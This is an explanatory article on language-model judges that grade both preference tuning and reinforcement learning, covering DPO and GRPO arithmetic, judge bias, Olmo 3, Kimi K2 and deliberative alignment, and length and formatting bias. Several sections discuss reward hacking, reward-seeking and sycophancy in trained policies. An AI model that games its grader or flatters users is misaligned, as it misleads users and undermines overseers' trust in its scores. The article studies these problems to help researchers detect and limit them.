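# Language-model judges that grade both preference tuning and later reinforcement learning

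## How a language model's grades become training signal

A language-model judge is a language model that scores or compares answers, usually from another model. Developers use judges to rank chatbots and to train models. In training, the judge's output determines which answers the model being trained, called the policy, becomes more likely to give. Preference labels or scores that come from a model instead of a person are called AI feedback.

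The reasons for using a language model as a judge are mostly practical. A program can check a sum or run tests on code, but no rule or test can check a poem or a piece of advice. Researchers call tasks like these non-verifiable. People can rate the answers, but paying them to rate every one is slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The agreement rate doesn't show whether the remaining disagreements are random or systematic, which matters a great deal for training.

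Many training pipelines use a judge twice, first to choose which answers the policy should prefer and later to score the policy's own answers. If the same judge, or a closely related judge or rubric, provides the signal both times, it is a shared grader, and any bias it has can affect the policy twice.

### One prompt, three stages

Suppose a user writes: "My sister has asked to borrow money again. How do I say no without starting a fight?"

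Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the policy learns to imitate given answers. Someone supplies a good reply to the sister question, and training raises the probability of each word in it. This stage needs no judge. Afterwards the policy can answer the question in many ways. Some answers are brief, some have headings, and a few end with a paragraph validating the user's feelings.

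Next, in preference tuning, the judge sees the prompt and two answers and picks the first, the second or a tie. Suppose answer A offers two sentences the user could say to her sister, answer B offers the same two sentences plus the paragraph about valid feelings, and the judge picks B. B becomes the "chosen" answer and A the "rejected" one, and training makes answers like B more likely relative to answers like A. The policy need not have written either answer. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers often collect the answers from other models and have a judge rank them.

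In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the policy writes new answers to the sister question and the judge grades each one. The simplest grade is a single number. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave one version of their judge only the prompt and the answer and asked for a rating from 1 to 10, which they rescaled to between 0 and 1.

Their main method added a rubric, a list of criteria specific to each prompt. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria per prompt from a reference answer and gave each a weight. A rubric for the sister question might read: offers wording the user can say aloud (weight 5), refuses clearly (4), suggests some other form of help (3), blames the sister (−2). The judge marks each criterion 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) combines these verdicts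 into one reward. Ignoring the weights' signs, it adds the weights of the good criteria that hold and the bad ones that don't, then divides by the total of all weights. An answer with verdicts 1, 1, 0, 0 earns (5 + 4 + 2) / 14, or 0.79. A rubric narrows what the judge has to decide, but a lenient verdict still raises the reward. If the judge counts "be there for her" as another form of help, the same answer earns 1.0.

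A judge can also read a whole rubric and return one overall rating instead of separate verdicts. This variant worked best for Gunjal and colleagues. On a medical benchmark, models trained with it scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than models trained with a plain 1-to-10 rating. GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the benchmark, so some of the gain may come from learning what that judge rates highly rather than from giving better answers.

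The same judge can make different mistakes in each stage because the grading format changes. A pairwise judge compares two answers, while a pointwise judge grades one answer alone. Only pairwise judging can favor an answer because it comes first. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts only 65% of the time. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that adding superficial features a judge favors flipped pairwise preferences in about 35% of cases and pointwise scores in 9%.

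Scores, however, can be too coarse to separate two answers. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge gave identical scores to 67% of pairs, and asking it directly which answer was better recovered some of the lost signal. The two findings are compatible, since a format can detect small differences and also react to the wrong ones. A judge that favours the valid-feelings paragraph in a head-to-head comparison may barely notice it when scoring. The overlap should be larger when developers build their preference pairs from scores. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that this can be done by adding up each answer's rubric verdicts and marking the one with the higher total as preferred.

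### What a pair can teach

A common method of preference tuning is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced. Before DPO, the standard recipe was to fit a separate reward model to the preferences and then run reinforcement learning against it, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. DPO skips the reward model. For a prompt $x$ with chosen answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, its loss is

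$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1.

Each $\hat r$ is an implicit reward, computed from the policy itself:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model (normally a frozen copy of the SFT model), and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the policy near the reference. An answer has a positive implicit reward if the policy now gives it more probability than the reference does. The expression comes from the older recipe. With a drift penalty, the best policy for a reward $r$ multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales. Solving for $r$ gives the log-ratio above plus a term that depends only on the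 prompt, and that term cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, draw out the consequence: preference data can identify reward differences between answers to the same prompt, never the absolute level.

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If $\beta$ = 0.1 and training makes answer B twenty times more likely than under the reference and answer A twenty times less likely, the gap in implicit reward grows to about 0.6 and the loss falls to 0.44. The updates shrink as the gap widens, because Rafailov and colleagues' gradient weights each pair by how badly the policy still ranks it.

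What B and A have in common gets no such push. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, prove that the policy with the lowest DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected answers. Where the two agree, the ratio is 1 and the reference model stands unchanged. Pan and colleagues also show that an answer outside the pool of compared answers gets no update at all. That result is an idealisation, since a real network stores all its answers in the same parameters, and pushing up one reassuring paragraph will push up others on other prompts. But the thing that spreads is still a difference between chosen and rejected text.

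Curci and colleagues quantify how visible such a difference is. Suppose a surface feature appears in a share $p_c$ of chosen answers and $p_r$ of rejected ones, independently within each pair. Someone who looked only at that feature could guess which answer was chosen with accuracy ½ + ½|$p_c$ − $p_r$|. If the paragraph telling users their feelings are valid appears in 70% of chosen answers and 40% of rejected ones, the guess is right 65% of the time, whether or not the paragraph improves the answer.

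One set of preference-tuning experiments used no judge and always took the chosen answer from the larger of two models. Training one small model, OLMo2-1B-SFT, on these pairs barely changed its average benchmark score (−0.14 points), while the original data, which came from many models and was ranked by a judge, raised it by 4.80 points. Mixing answers from many models helped because no single model's habits were correlated with the chosen or rejected label. However, the accompanying proof assumes that whoever picks the winner responds only to features that should count. A biased judge violates that assumption, and adding more models won't remove the judge's bias.

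### What a group of scores can teach

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), has the policy write several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the rest. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Every token of the answer becomes more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Clipping limits the size of each update, and many versions add a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

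Suppose the policy writes eight answers to the sister question and the judge gives them scores of 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 and 9. The mean is 6, and the squared deviations sum to 16. Dividing 16 by seven (one less than the group size) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 1.51. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which gives −1.32 for the 4, −0.66 for each 5, zero for each 6, +0.66 for the 7 and +1.98 for the 9.

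Suppose the top answer deserved a 7 but got two extra points for its valid-feelings paragraph. With fair scores, the mean would be 5.75 and the standard deviation 1.04, and both sevens would have an advantage of +1.21. The bias raised one of them to +1.98 and lowered the other, equally good, to +0.66. It also reduced the three sixes' advantage from +0.24 to zero. Because the advantage applies to every token, training reinforces the top answer's useful advice and its paragraph of reassurance equally. The paragraph's own effect on the score becomes clear only over many prompts.

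Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of increasing advantages in groups where nearly every answer gets the same grade, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. If a judge returns only accept or reject and accepts one answer in a group of eight, that answer gets an advantage of 2.47. If it accepts six, each accepted answer gets 0.54.

GRPO resembles DPO in that a bonus the judge gives to all eight answers cancels out. The main difference is that DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs, whereas in GRPO the judge grades answers written by the current policy, which changes during training. If the policy ends an answer by assuring the user that the advice covers everything she needs, the judge will grade that answer even if the phrase appeared in no preference pair. If the answer scores above the group's mean, training will make the phrase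 more common.

Training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy samples it and the judge rewards it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) starts from this condition and multiplies the rates of sampling and reward to get what it calls exposure. *DeepSeekMath* gives an early hint of the same limit, on maths problems scored by a trained reward model instead of a judge. Reinforcement learning made the majority answer among many samples right more often, but it did not raise the chance that at least one sample was right. The researchers took this to mean that training made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, and suspected that their narrow set of questions and simple sampling were partly responsible.

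### Bias, noise and reward hacking

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

The first term is the true quality of the answer, $B$ is bias and $\epsilon$ is noise. In the group of eight, the top answer's 9 was a true quality of 7 plus a bias of 2. Noise can mislead a single update, but it largely averages out over many updates because its direction varies. Bias pushes the same way on every prompt where the feature appears, so its effect accumulates.

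Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. Wang and colleagues define it as a rise over training in the average bias of the policy's scores while average true quality stays flat or falls. This strict definition excludes a policy that gives better advice and more reassurance each week, even though the judge's bias toward reassurance is clearly shaping it.

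Nobody can observe true quality directly on a non-verifiable task. Researchers therefore use a reference judge, a stronger judge or panel that checks whether the training judge's scores are deserved but supplies no reward. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of three frontier models and treated it as a better reference, but not as ground truth. Even a judge that applied the rubric perfectly would miss anything important that the rubric omits.

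### Fade, persist or grow

Suppose 10% of a model's answers include a paragraph telling users their feelings are valid, and a judge's bias during preference tuning raises that share to 40%. During later reinforcement learning with the same judge, the share may fall back, stay near 40% or rise further. A habit that is still present, or stronger, at a later stage is called carry-over.

The formulas allow the habit to grow, fade or persist. Growth is the natural guess, because a policy that already writes the paragraph in 40% of its answers gives the judge many chances to reward it. The habit could fade if the judge's bias appears in pairwise comparisons but not in scores, or if the paragraph displaces advice that a rubric rewards more. It could persist if preference tuning pushes the share close to 100%, because when all eight answers in a group contain the paragraph, the bonus cancels and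 GRPO has no signal to strengthen or weaken the habit.

Suppose the same biased judge grades both stages, and responses with a habit it scores too highly become more common during reinforcement learning. This wouldn't prove that preference tuning contributed, since reinforcement learning alone might have produced the habit. Testing this requires a comparison with a second policy that was preference-tuned with an unbiased judge and then trained by reinforcement learning with the same biased judge. Few experiments vary the judge separately at each stage.

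The question also bears on reward-seeking, which means choosing actions because they are expected to earn reward, whatever the task. Reinforcement can strengthen only what a model already sometimes does, so it cannot strengthen reward-seeking in a model that never considers its grader. Preference tuning against a judge partly trains a model to please a grader. The model may learn only to write reassuring paragraphs, or it may also develop some tendency to work out what the grader will accept and write that. A judge that sees only the finished answer would reward both alike. If the model does develop that tendency, later reinforcement learning could strengthen it into reward-seeking.

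## Training pipelines that use judges at more than one stage

Pipelines with a judge at two stages differ in how much the stages have in common. At one extreme, both stages use the same model weights and the same prompt. A developer can also keep the model but change the prompt, such as by asking for comparisons between answers in preference tuning and scores in reinforcement learning. Some pipelines use two models from the same family, or two reward models trained on the same language model's labels. In others, unrelated judges use the same rubric. A policy can also grade its own answers, in which case the judge and the policy start with the same standard for a good answer.

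These differences affect which errors can recur. For example, if the model's paragraph telling users their feelings are valid scores well only because of one judge's bias, replacing that judge before reinforcement learning may end the undeserved reward. But if the rubric contains a line such as "acknowledges the user's feelings", any new judge using that rubric will keep rewarding the paragraph, and a more accurate judge will do so more reliably.

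### Early pipelines

Reusing one written standard across training stages goes back to Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022). The company wanted to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers, so it wrote a list of principles, the constitution, and had a language model apply them. In the supervised phase, a model answers a prompt, criticises its own answer and rewrites it, and learns to imitate the rewritten answers. In the reinforcement-learning phase, the fine-tuned model produces pairs of answers, and a model picks the better answer in each pair. A separate preference model learns from those choices and supplies the reward.

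Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* confirms that the principles guide both phases. The model uses them to revise answers in the first phase and to judge answers in the second, so a flaw in the principles can affect both. Suppose a principle asks for a caring tone and the model interprets this as a call for reassurance. It will add reassuring paragraphs to its revisions, training on those revisions will make such paragraphs common, and the feedback model will then prefer answers that contain them. All the feedback on harmlessness came from AI, so there were no human labels on harmlessness to counteract this preference.

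The preference model is trained on a language model's choices, so it learns that model's biases and adds errors of its own. Two reward models trained on the same AI labels could score many answers differently and still share a bias from those labels, such as favouring answers that include a reassuring paragraph.

UltraFeedback, a dataset from 2023, helped make language-model ratings a standard part of preference tuning. GPT-4 rated several answers to each prompt, and developers used the ratings to select chosen and rejected answers. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used the same judging prompts with a newer judge, GPT-4.1, in *Olmo 3*. If the wording of those prompts favors a particular kind of answer, changing the judge won't remove that bias.

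*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) used the policy as its own judge. The model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them and trains with DPO on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. The updated model then repeats the process, so each later judge has been trained on the previous judge's scores. Answers grew longer from round to round. The longer answers may have been better, or the judge may have favored length. The method used only preference tuning, with no separate reinforcement-learning stage.

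### One judge as filter and as reward

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) describes the safety training of the company's o-series reasoning models, which learn the text of written safety specifications and learn to reason about them before answering. The method uses a judge twice. According to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), an outside study, a reward model first filters sets of prompt, reasoning and answer to produce the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data. A reward model written with the same symbol later provides the reward for reinforcement learning. BlueDot's explainer, *Deliberative alignment*, describes this second step as a judge model scoring responses against the safety specification.

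This pipeline comes close to the strict case, in which one judge applies one standard at two stages. The judge's task still changes somewhat, because the filter covers both the reasoning and the answer, while BlueDot's description of the reward mentions only the response. The first stage is also SFT rather than preference tuning, so the judge only selects examples for the policy to imitate and doesn't provide comparisons between answers.

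A judge used as a filter can still pass on its bias. Suppose one in ten candidate answers opens by naming the safety rule it follows, and the judge accepts 90% of those answers but only 60% of the rest. Out of 100 candidates, 9 with the opening and 54 without it get through, so the share with the opening rises from 10% to 14%. If the judge accepted only 10% of the rest, the share would reach 50%. The filter multiplies the odds of the opening in the training data by the ratio of the two acceptance rates. A lenient filter therefore changes little, but a strict one can have as large an effect as preference tuning. If the same judge then provides the reward, more of the answers it scores will have the opening than would have without the filter.

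In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz similarly objected that the method invites the AI to shape some of its own training criteria and then makes it the judge of its own outputs. He said the approach would frighten him as a primary alignment strategy. People write the specification, so the judge can't invent the standard, but the judge still has to interpret the specification, and a policy with similar training may misread the same sentence in the same way.

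### Olmo 3 and Tülu 3

The Allen Institute for AI has published much more detail about Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 or 32 billion parameters. The release includes the training data, the code and the judge's prompt. Olmo 3 Think writes out long reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. Both go through SFT, DPO and a variant of GRPO.

Tülu 3, an earlier recipe, used a judge only for preference tuning. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, report that its preference pairs all came from a GPT judge and that its reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards. A habit that the GPT judge favored might survive reinforcement learning, but no judge would reward it again at that stage.

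| Model | What decides the chosen answer in DPO | Prompts in reinforcement learning | General chat prompts among them | Judge for chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | The larger of two models always wins | 104,869 | 21,387 (20%) | Qwen3 32B, thinking off |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | The larger model wins in about half the pairs; GPT-4.1 ranks most of the others | 171,950 | 49,950 (29%) | Qwen3 32B, thinking off |
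| Tülu 3 | A GPT judge ranks all pairs | Verifiable tasks only | None | None |

Olmo 3 Think uses no judge in preference tuning. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B writes every chosen answer with its thinking mode on, and the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B writes every rejected one. The 32B Olmo model trained on pairs for 200,000 prompts, and the 7B Olmo model trained on 150,000 pairs. In reinforcement learning, Qwen3 32B scores chat answers with its thinking mode off.

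Using the same model to write the chosen answers in one stage and judge in the next is a weaker form of sharing than using it as the judge in both. The preference pairs push the policy towards whatever separates the large model's answers from the small one's, and Qwen3 32B may not reward all of that when it grades. A habit is rewarded in both stages only if the judge also has some self-preference, a tendency to favour text like its own. DPO on the pairs also doesn't simply turn the policy into a copy of the author. When Ettinger and colleagues trained a 7B development model to imitate the chosen answers, its average benchmark score fell from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Rerunning the last stage with a judge from another model family would show how much sharing a model matters.

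The judge writes a short explanation and then gives a score from 1 to 10, which is converted to a reward between 0 and 1. The criteria in its prompt are helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, creativity, the right level of detail and whether the answer follows the user's explicit constraints. Where the task has a reference answer, the judge compares the two and may give full marks to any valid variation. The judge has a lot of discretion in assessing creativity and level of detail. A reply to the woman whose sister wants money could gain on both by adding a paragraph about her feelings.

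For two of the three chat sources, the judge has reference answers to grade against. One source consists of exam questions, and for the other the developers extracted references from existing training data. The judge appears to work without a reference only on the third, WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. WildChat makes up 7% of the reinforcement-learning prompts for Think and 11% for Instruct. Rules and tests check the maths, code and instruction-following tasks, which make up most of the rest.

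Ettinger and colleagues removed the KL penalty from GRPO, which discourages the policy from drifting away from the reference model. This also affects what the judge can do, because nothing directly holds the policy near the DPO model, and behaviours learned in preference tuning can fade or grow more easily. They found that removing the penalty caused neither instability nor over-optimisation.

They also stopped dividing by the standard deviation. In the earlier group of eight, the top answer scored three points above the mean and had an advantage of 1.98. Without that division, and with scores divided by ten, its advantage is 0.3. When the policy solves a maths problem in four of eight attempts, each correct answer has an advantage of 0.5. Closely spaced chat scores therefore change the policy less than pass-or-fail rewards do, which limits both the damage from a slightly biased judge and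 the benefit from a good one.

The researchers also credit the chat judge's reward with keeping chat answers well formed. When they trained only on instructions with checkable constraints, the policy followed constraints better but scored lower on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark that a language model grades. The policy kept its AlpacaEval score when they trained on the full mix, which includes judged chat.

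### GPT-4.1's roles in Olmo 3 Instruct

Olmo 3 Instruct uses a judge model in each of the two later stages, but the two judges are different models from different companies. Blank and colleagues, who studied the pipeline because sycophancy rose during its DPO stage, report that its preference data contains about 125,000 pairs that follow the larger-model rule, another 125,000 that GPT-4.1 ranked, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations.

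For each GPT-ranked pair, Ettinger and colleagues collected four answers from a pool of more than twenty models. GPT-4.1 judged them, and the best became the chosen answer and the worst the rejected one. An early version of this pipeline averaged 55.4 on a set of benchmarks, against 55.5 for the previous Olmo generation's preference data. The researchers suspected that the pairs had little contrast because nearly all the answers were too good. Requiring two weaker models in every group of four and always rejecting the worst answer raised the average to 57.4. Adding the larger-model pairs raised it to 60.4. GPT-4.1 worked better as the judge than GPT-5.

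GPT-4.1 also wrote some of the SFT answers, replacing older ones by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The answers it ranked for preference tuning included its own, and it graded AlpacaEval. A policy could therefore learn GPT-4.1's style by imitation, be tuned further toward that style by rankings that favor it, and then score well on AlpacaEval with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

Training on GPT-4.1's judgments was evidently not necessary for a high score on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4.1 was also the judge. The early GPT-4.1 pipeline raised the score to 47.5, from 35.2 with the older preference data, while the average over all benchmarks hardly changed. This might suggest that the gain came from using the same judge for training and evaluation, but the larger-model pairs alone, which no judge had ranked, reached 46.1.

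During reinforcement learning, which used Qwen3 32B as the chat judge, the 32B Instruct model's AlpacaEval score fell from 69.7 after DPO to 59.8 in the final model, and the 7B model's fell from 43.3 to 40.9. The change of judge may be one reason, since there is no particular reason for Qwen3 32B to favour the same responses as GPT-4.1. But 71% of the prompts were for other tasks, so the fall could equally be a side effect of training on maths and code.

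In a fifth of the GPT-ranked pairs, the chosen answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one. The larger-model pairs had a similar gap, because larger models write longer answers. Before training, Ettinger and colleagues filtered the chat and multi-turn data to keep only pairs whose answers differed by no more than 100 tokens. The DPO loss also divided each answer's log-ratio by its length. The filter lowered scores on some maths benchmarks after DPO, but the model trained on the filtered pairs did better after reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues guess that, for the 7B model, shorter answers made better use of a fixed limit of about 8,000 tokens.

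Such a filter weakens one tendency before the next stage but does not change the next judge. If Qwen3 32B gives longer answers higher scores, reinforcement learning can bring long answers back.

Ettinger and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on the 7B Think model with and without DPO beforehand. The average score was 74.1 with DPO and 71.9 without it, each from a single evaluation run. The DPO model kept its lead on AlpacaEval throughout reinforcement learning, so some effect of preference tuning clearly lasted. But the experiment didn't compare different judges, and no judge graded Think's preference pairs, so the lead isn't evidence that a judge's errors carried over from one stage to another.

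### When a model grades its own answers

*Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a model from Moonshot AI, describes grading by language models in both SFT and reinforcement learning. To make SFT data, the developers simulate conversations in which an agent uses software tools. A judge checks each conversation against a rubric written for that task, and only the successful ones are used for training. In reinforcement learning on tasks such as creative writing, K2 acts as the critic and compares its own answers in pairs. The report describes the SFT judge only as an "LLM-based judge", so it is unclear whether the same model judges both stages.

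K2's critic first learned to judge during SFT, from a mixture of public and in-house preference data. If a language model produced any of the public labels, the critic learned that model's preferences. During reinforcement learning, the developers keep updating the critic with results from tasks that have checkable answers, which they expect to improve its judgement on subjective tasks. This may well help the critic spot faulty reasoning, but it is less obvious why learning which programs pass their tests would correct a preference for reassuring paragraphs.

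Moonshot's rubrics include rules meant to counter such weaknesses. One forbids opening with a compliment to the user or the question, and another targets any sentence that explains why the answer is good. But K2, the critic, can weigh most of the rubrics against its own "internal priors", so it may not apply a given rule.

*Kimi K2* acknowledges that the rules may also lead the model to overstate its certainty, because they penalise hedges such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single decisive answer. For example, when asked about the sister and the loan, a policy could learn to give one confident script, where a good adviser would first say that it depends on the sister.

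A developer who lets a policy grade itself must also decide whether the judge should change during training. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge throughout. The judge compares the policy's answers two at a time under one criterion, and an answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. In a group of eight, an answer that beats five of the other seven gets a reward of 0.71. Every 100 training steps, a new criterion joins the rubric and receives half the total weight, so the policy cannot benefit for long from a single loophole. On creative writing, human readers preferred the trained model to the original Qwen3-4B 70.5% of the time. Since people made that comparison, the policy must have learned more than how to score well with its judge.

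*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the current policy as the judge, so the judge changes with every update. The tasks are software repairs, and tests decide whether an attempt passes. In the main setup, the policy compares only failed attempts with one another, and its verdict changes their reward by at most 0.15 in either direction, so a failed attempt can never get a higher reward than a successful one. When judging, the policy also sees a correct solution that it doesn't see while attempting the repair. With the judge's adjustments to the reward, the success rate of Qwen3-14B on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified rose from 32.1% to 34.7%. Random bonuses of the same size did not reproduce the gains.

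When the same model is both policy and judge, training it also changes how it grades, and advice and creative writing have no tests to correct that grading. An update that makes the model more reassuring may also make it grade reassurance more leniently. A frozen copy of the judge avoids this risk because its blind spots, though still present, don't change during training.

### What companies disclose

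Companies often publish a grading method without saying which released models it trained. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by members of Alibaba's Qwen application team, uses an unmodified language model as the judge in reinforcement learning. The judge follows a "meta-rubric", a set of instructions for writing rubrics. Given two answers, it lists how they differ, writes criteria to fit those differences and scores each criterion from −2 to 2. A weighted average of these scores determines the preference. To save computation, the method compares each new answer with one randomly chosen answer from its group instead of all of them.

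The team refined the general meta-rubric by checking its verdicts against about 2,000 human-labelled pairs, so the standard doesn't rest on the model's judgment alone. The system returns preferences between two answers, so a developer could also use it to label DPO pairs. Both stages would then share a judge and a meta-rubric, though the detailed criteria would differ from pair to pair. Jia and colleagues report using the system only for reinforcement learning, where replacing a trained reward model with it improved results.

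OpenAI and Anthropic have also disclosed methods. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* presents rewards based on explicit rules as a way to use the company's own AI in safety training, which had usually relied on human feedback. Together with the accounts of deliberative alignment and the constitution, it shows what kinds of grader these companies have used and what standards the graders apply. But outsiders can't trace a current product stage by stage and see the judge's weights, its prompt and the number of answers it graded, as they can for much of Olmo 3.

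Carry-over between stages is hard for outside researchers to study. Deliberative alignment appears to use one judge at two stages, but OpenAI has not released the judge or the filtered data. Olmo 3 is open enough for others to retrain it with a different judge at either stage, but its own recipe never uses the same judge for both.

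## Judges' bias towards long answers and towards their own writing

A judge's error can reach the policy twice only if it is large enough to show in the preference pairs and again in the scores. Researchers have studied two errors for several years: a preference for long answers, and self-preference, or favouring text like the judge's own. Both are hard to measure, because a longer answer may be more useful and a strong model's own answer may be the best one available. (Some judges also accept answers with no content at all, which is a separate failure.)

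### Measuring length bias

The simplest measure of a judge's bias towards long answers is the correlation between the difference in the answers' lengths and the judge's verdict. This measure counts a preference for the longer answer as bias even when that answer is better. Suppose a woman asks what to say to her sister, who wants money. A reply that includes what to say if the sister gets upset is longer than a two-sentence script and probably better, and a judge that picks it has made no mistake.

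Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tested how much of a judge's preference for long answers comes from their content. GPT-4 was the pairwise judge, comparing altered GPT-4 answers with ordinary ones. When they repeated the same answer three times, its win rate fell below 50%. Long answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. But answers that GPT-4 wrote when asked to be thorough beat its ordinary answers, which in turn beat its concise ones. The judge mostly rewarded added information rather than word count, so a raw correlation between length and preference would overstate its bias.

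*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known correction for length. On AlpacaEval, a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline. The paper showed that length easily changed the result. The baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, won only 22.9% of comparisons against its own standard answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

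They then fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta\text{len}}{\text{std}(\Delta\text{len})} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

The $\theta$ terms capture the general strength of the model $m$ and the baseline $b$. The middle term captures the effect of length, where $\Delta\text{len}$ is how much longer the model's answer is and $\phi$ is how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function flattens out, so extra words matter less once an answer is already much longer. The last term allows for instructions that are harder for either the model or the baseline than for the other.

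Suppose $\phi$ = 0.6 and two models are equally good, so the other terms are zero. If one model's answer is longer by one standard deviation, its chance of winning is 61%. At three standard deviations, the chance is only 65%. Setting the length term to zero brings it back to 50%. Averaging these corrected predictions over all instructions gives the length-controlled win rate.

With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise and detailed prompts. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous models' answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. With 38 models, the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

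The correction treats everything that comes with length as bias, including useful information. Corrected scores agree more closely with human voters, which suggests that the correction removes more bias than merit on AlpacaEval, but that could easily differ for tasks where users want detail. The correction can also be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers down to a few characters and left only its best ones whole. The resulting set of answers won 3.7% of comparisons before correction and 25.9% after it. Regularising the length term reduced the corrected win rate to 12.2%. Dubois and colleagues suggest using the same correction in reinforcement learning, where a policy would have many more chances to find such tricks.

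When researchers already know which answer in each pair is better, they can measure length bias without a regression. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines it as a judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is better minus its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is. A judge that is right 90% of the time when the longer answer is better and 70% of the time when the shorter one is has a length bias of 0.20. Other researchers lengthen an answer without improving it and check whether the judge starts to prefer it.

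### Length bias in recent judges

Recent estimates disagree widely, even for the same models. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured the raw correlation between length and verdict on human-labelled pairs from the benchmark MT-Bench. The correlation never exceeded about 0.01 across 21 judges, including models released in early 2026, which would mean that length explains roughly a hundredth of a percent of the variation in verdicts. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) instead expanded fifty answers to about 2.8 times their length, in a way that should have left each pair tied. Its score is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the longer answer minus the share in which it picked the shorter.

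| Judge | Correlation with length, ordinary pairs | Net preference for the longer answer, expanded pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

Llama picked the expanded answer in 22 more pairs than it picked the original, but its verdicts on ordinary pairs hardly correlate with length. This is probably because ordinary answers also differ in correctness, tone and layout, which can offset the effect of length. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that the preferred answer tended to be more verbose in one dataset of ranked answers, Nectar, and less verbose in another, PPE Best-of-K. The correlation between verdicts and length therefore can't by itself show whether a judge has a length bias.

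Editing answers isolates length better, but an answer nearly three times as long may also contain new content. Fifty pairs is a small sample, and Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers rests on a margin of six. When Soumik cut answers short, so that the longer version was more complete, all five models chose the complete version 88% to 100% of the time.

He also found that formatting had a larger effect than length. Four of the five judges strongly preferred Markdown to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of these pairs, those four picked Markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators picked it 57% on average. Long answers often have headings and lists, so some of the apparent length bias in ordinary use may be a bias towards formatting.

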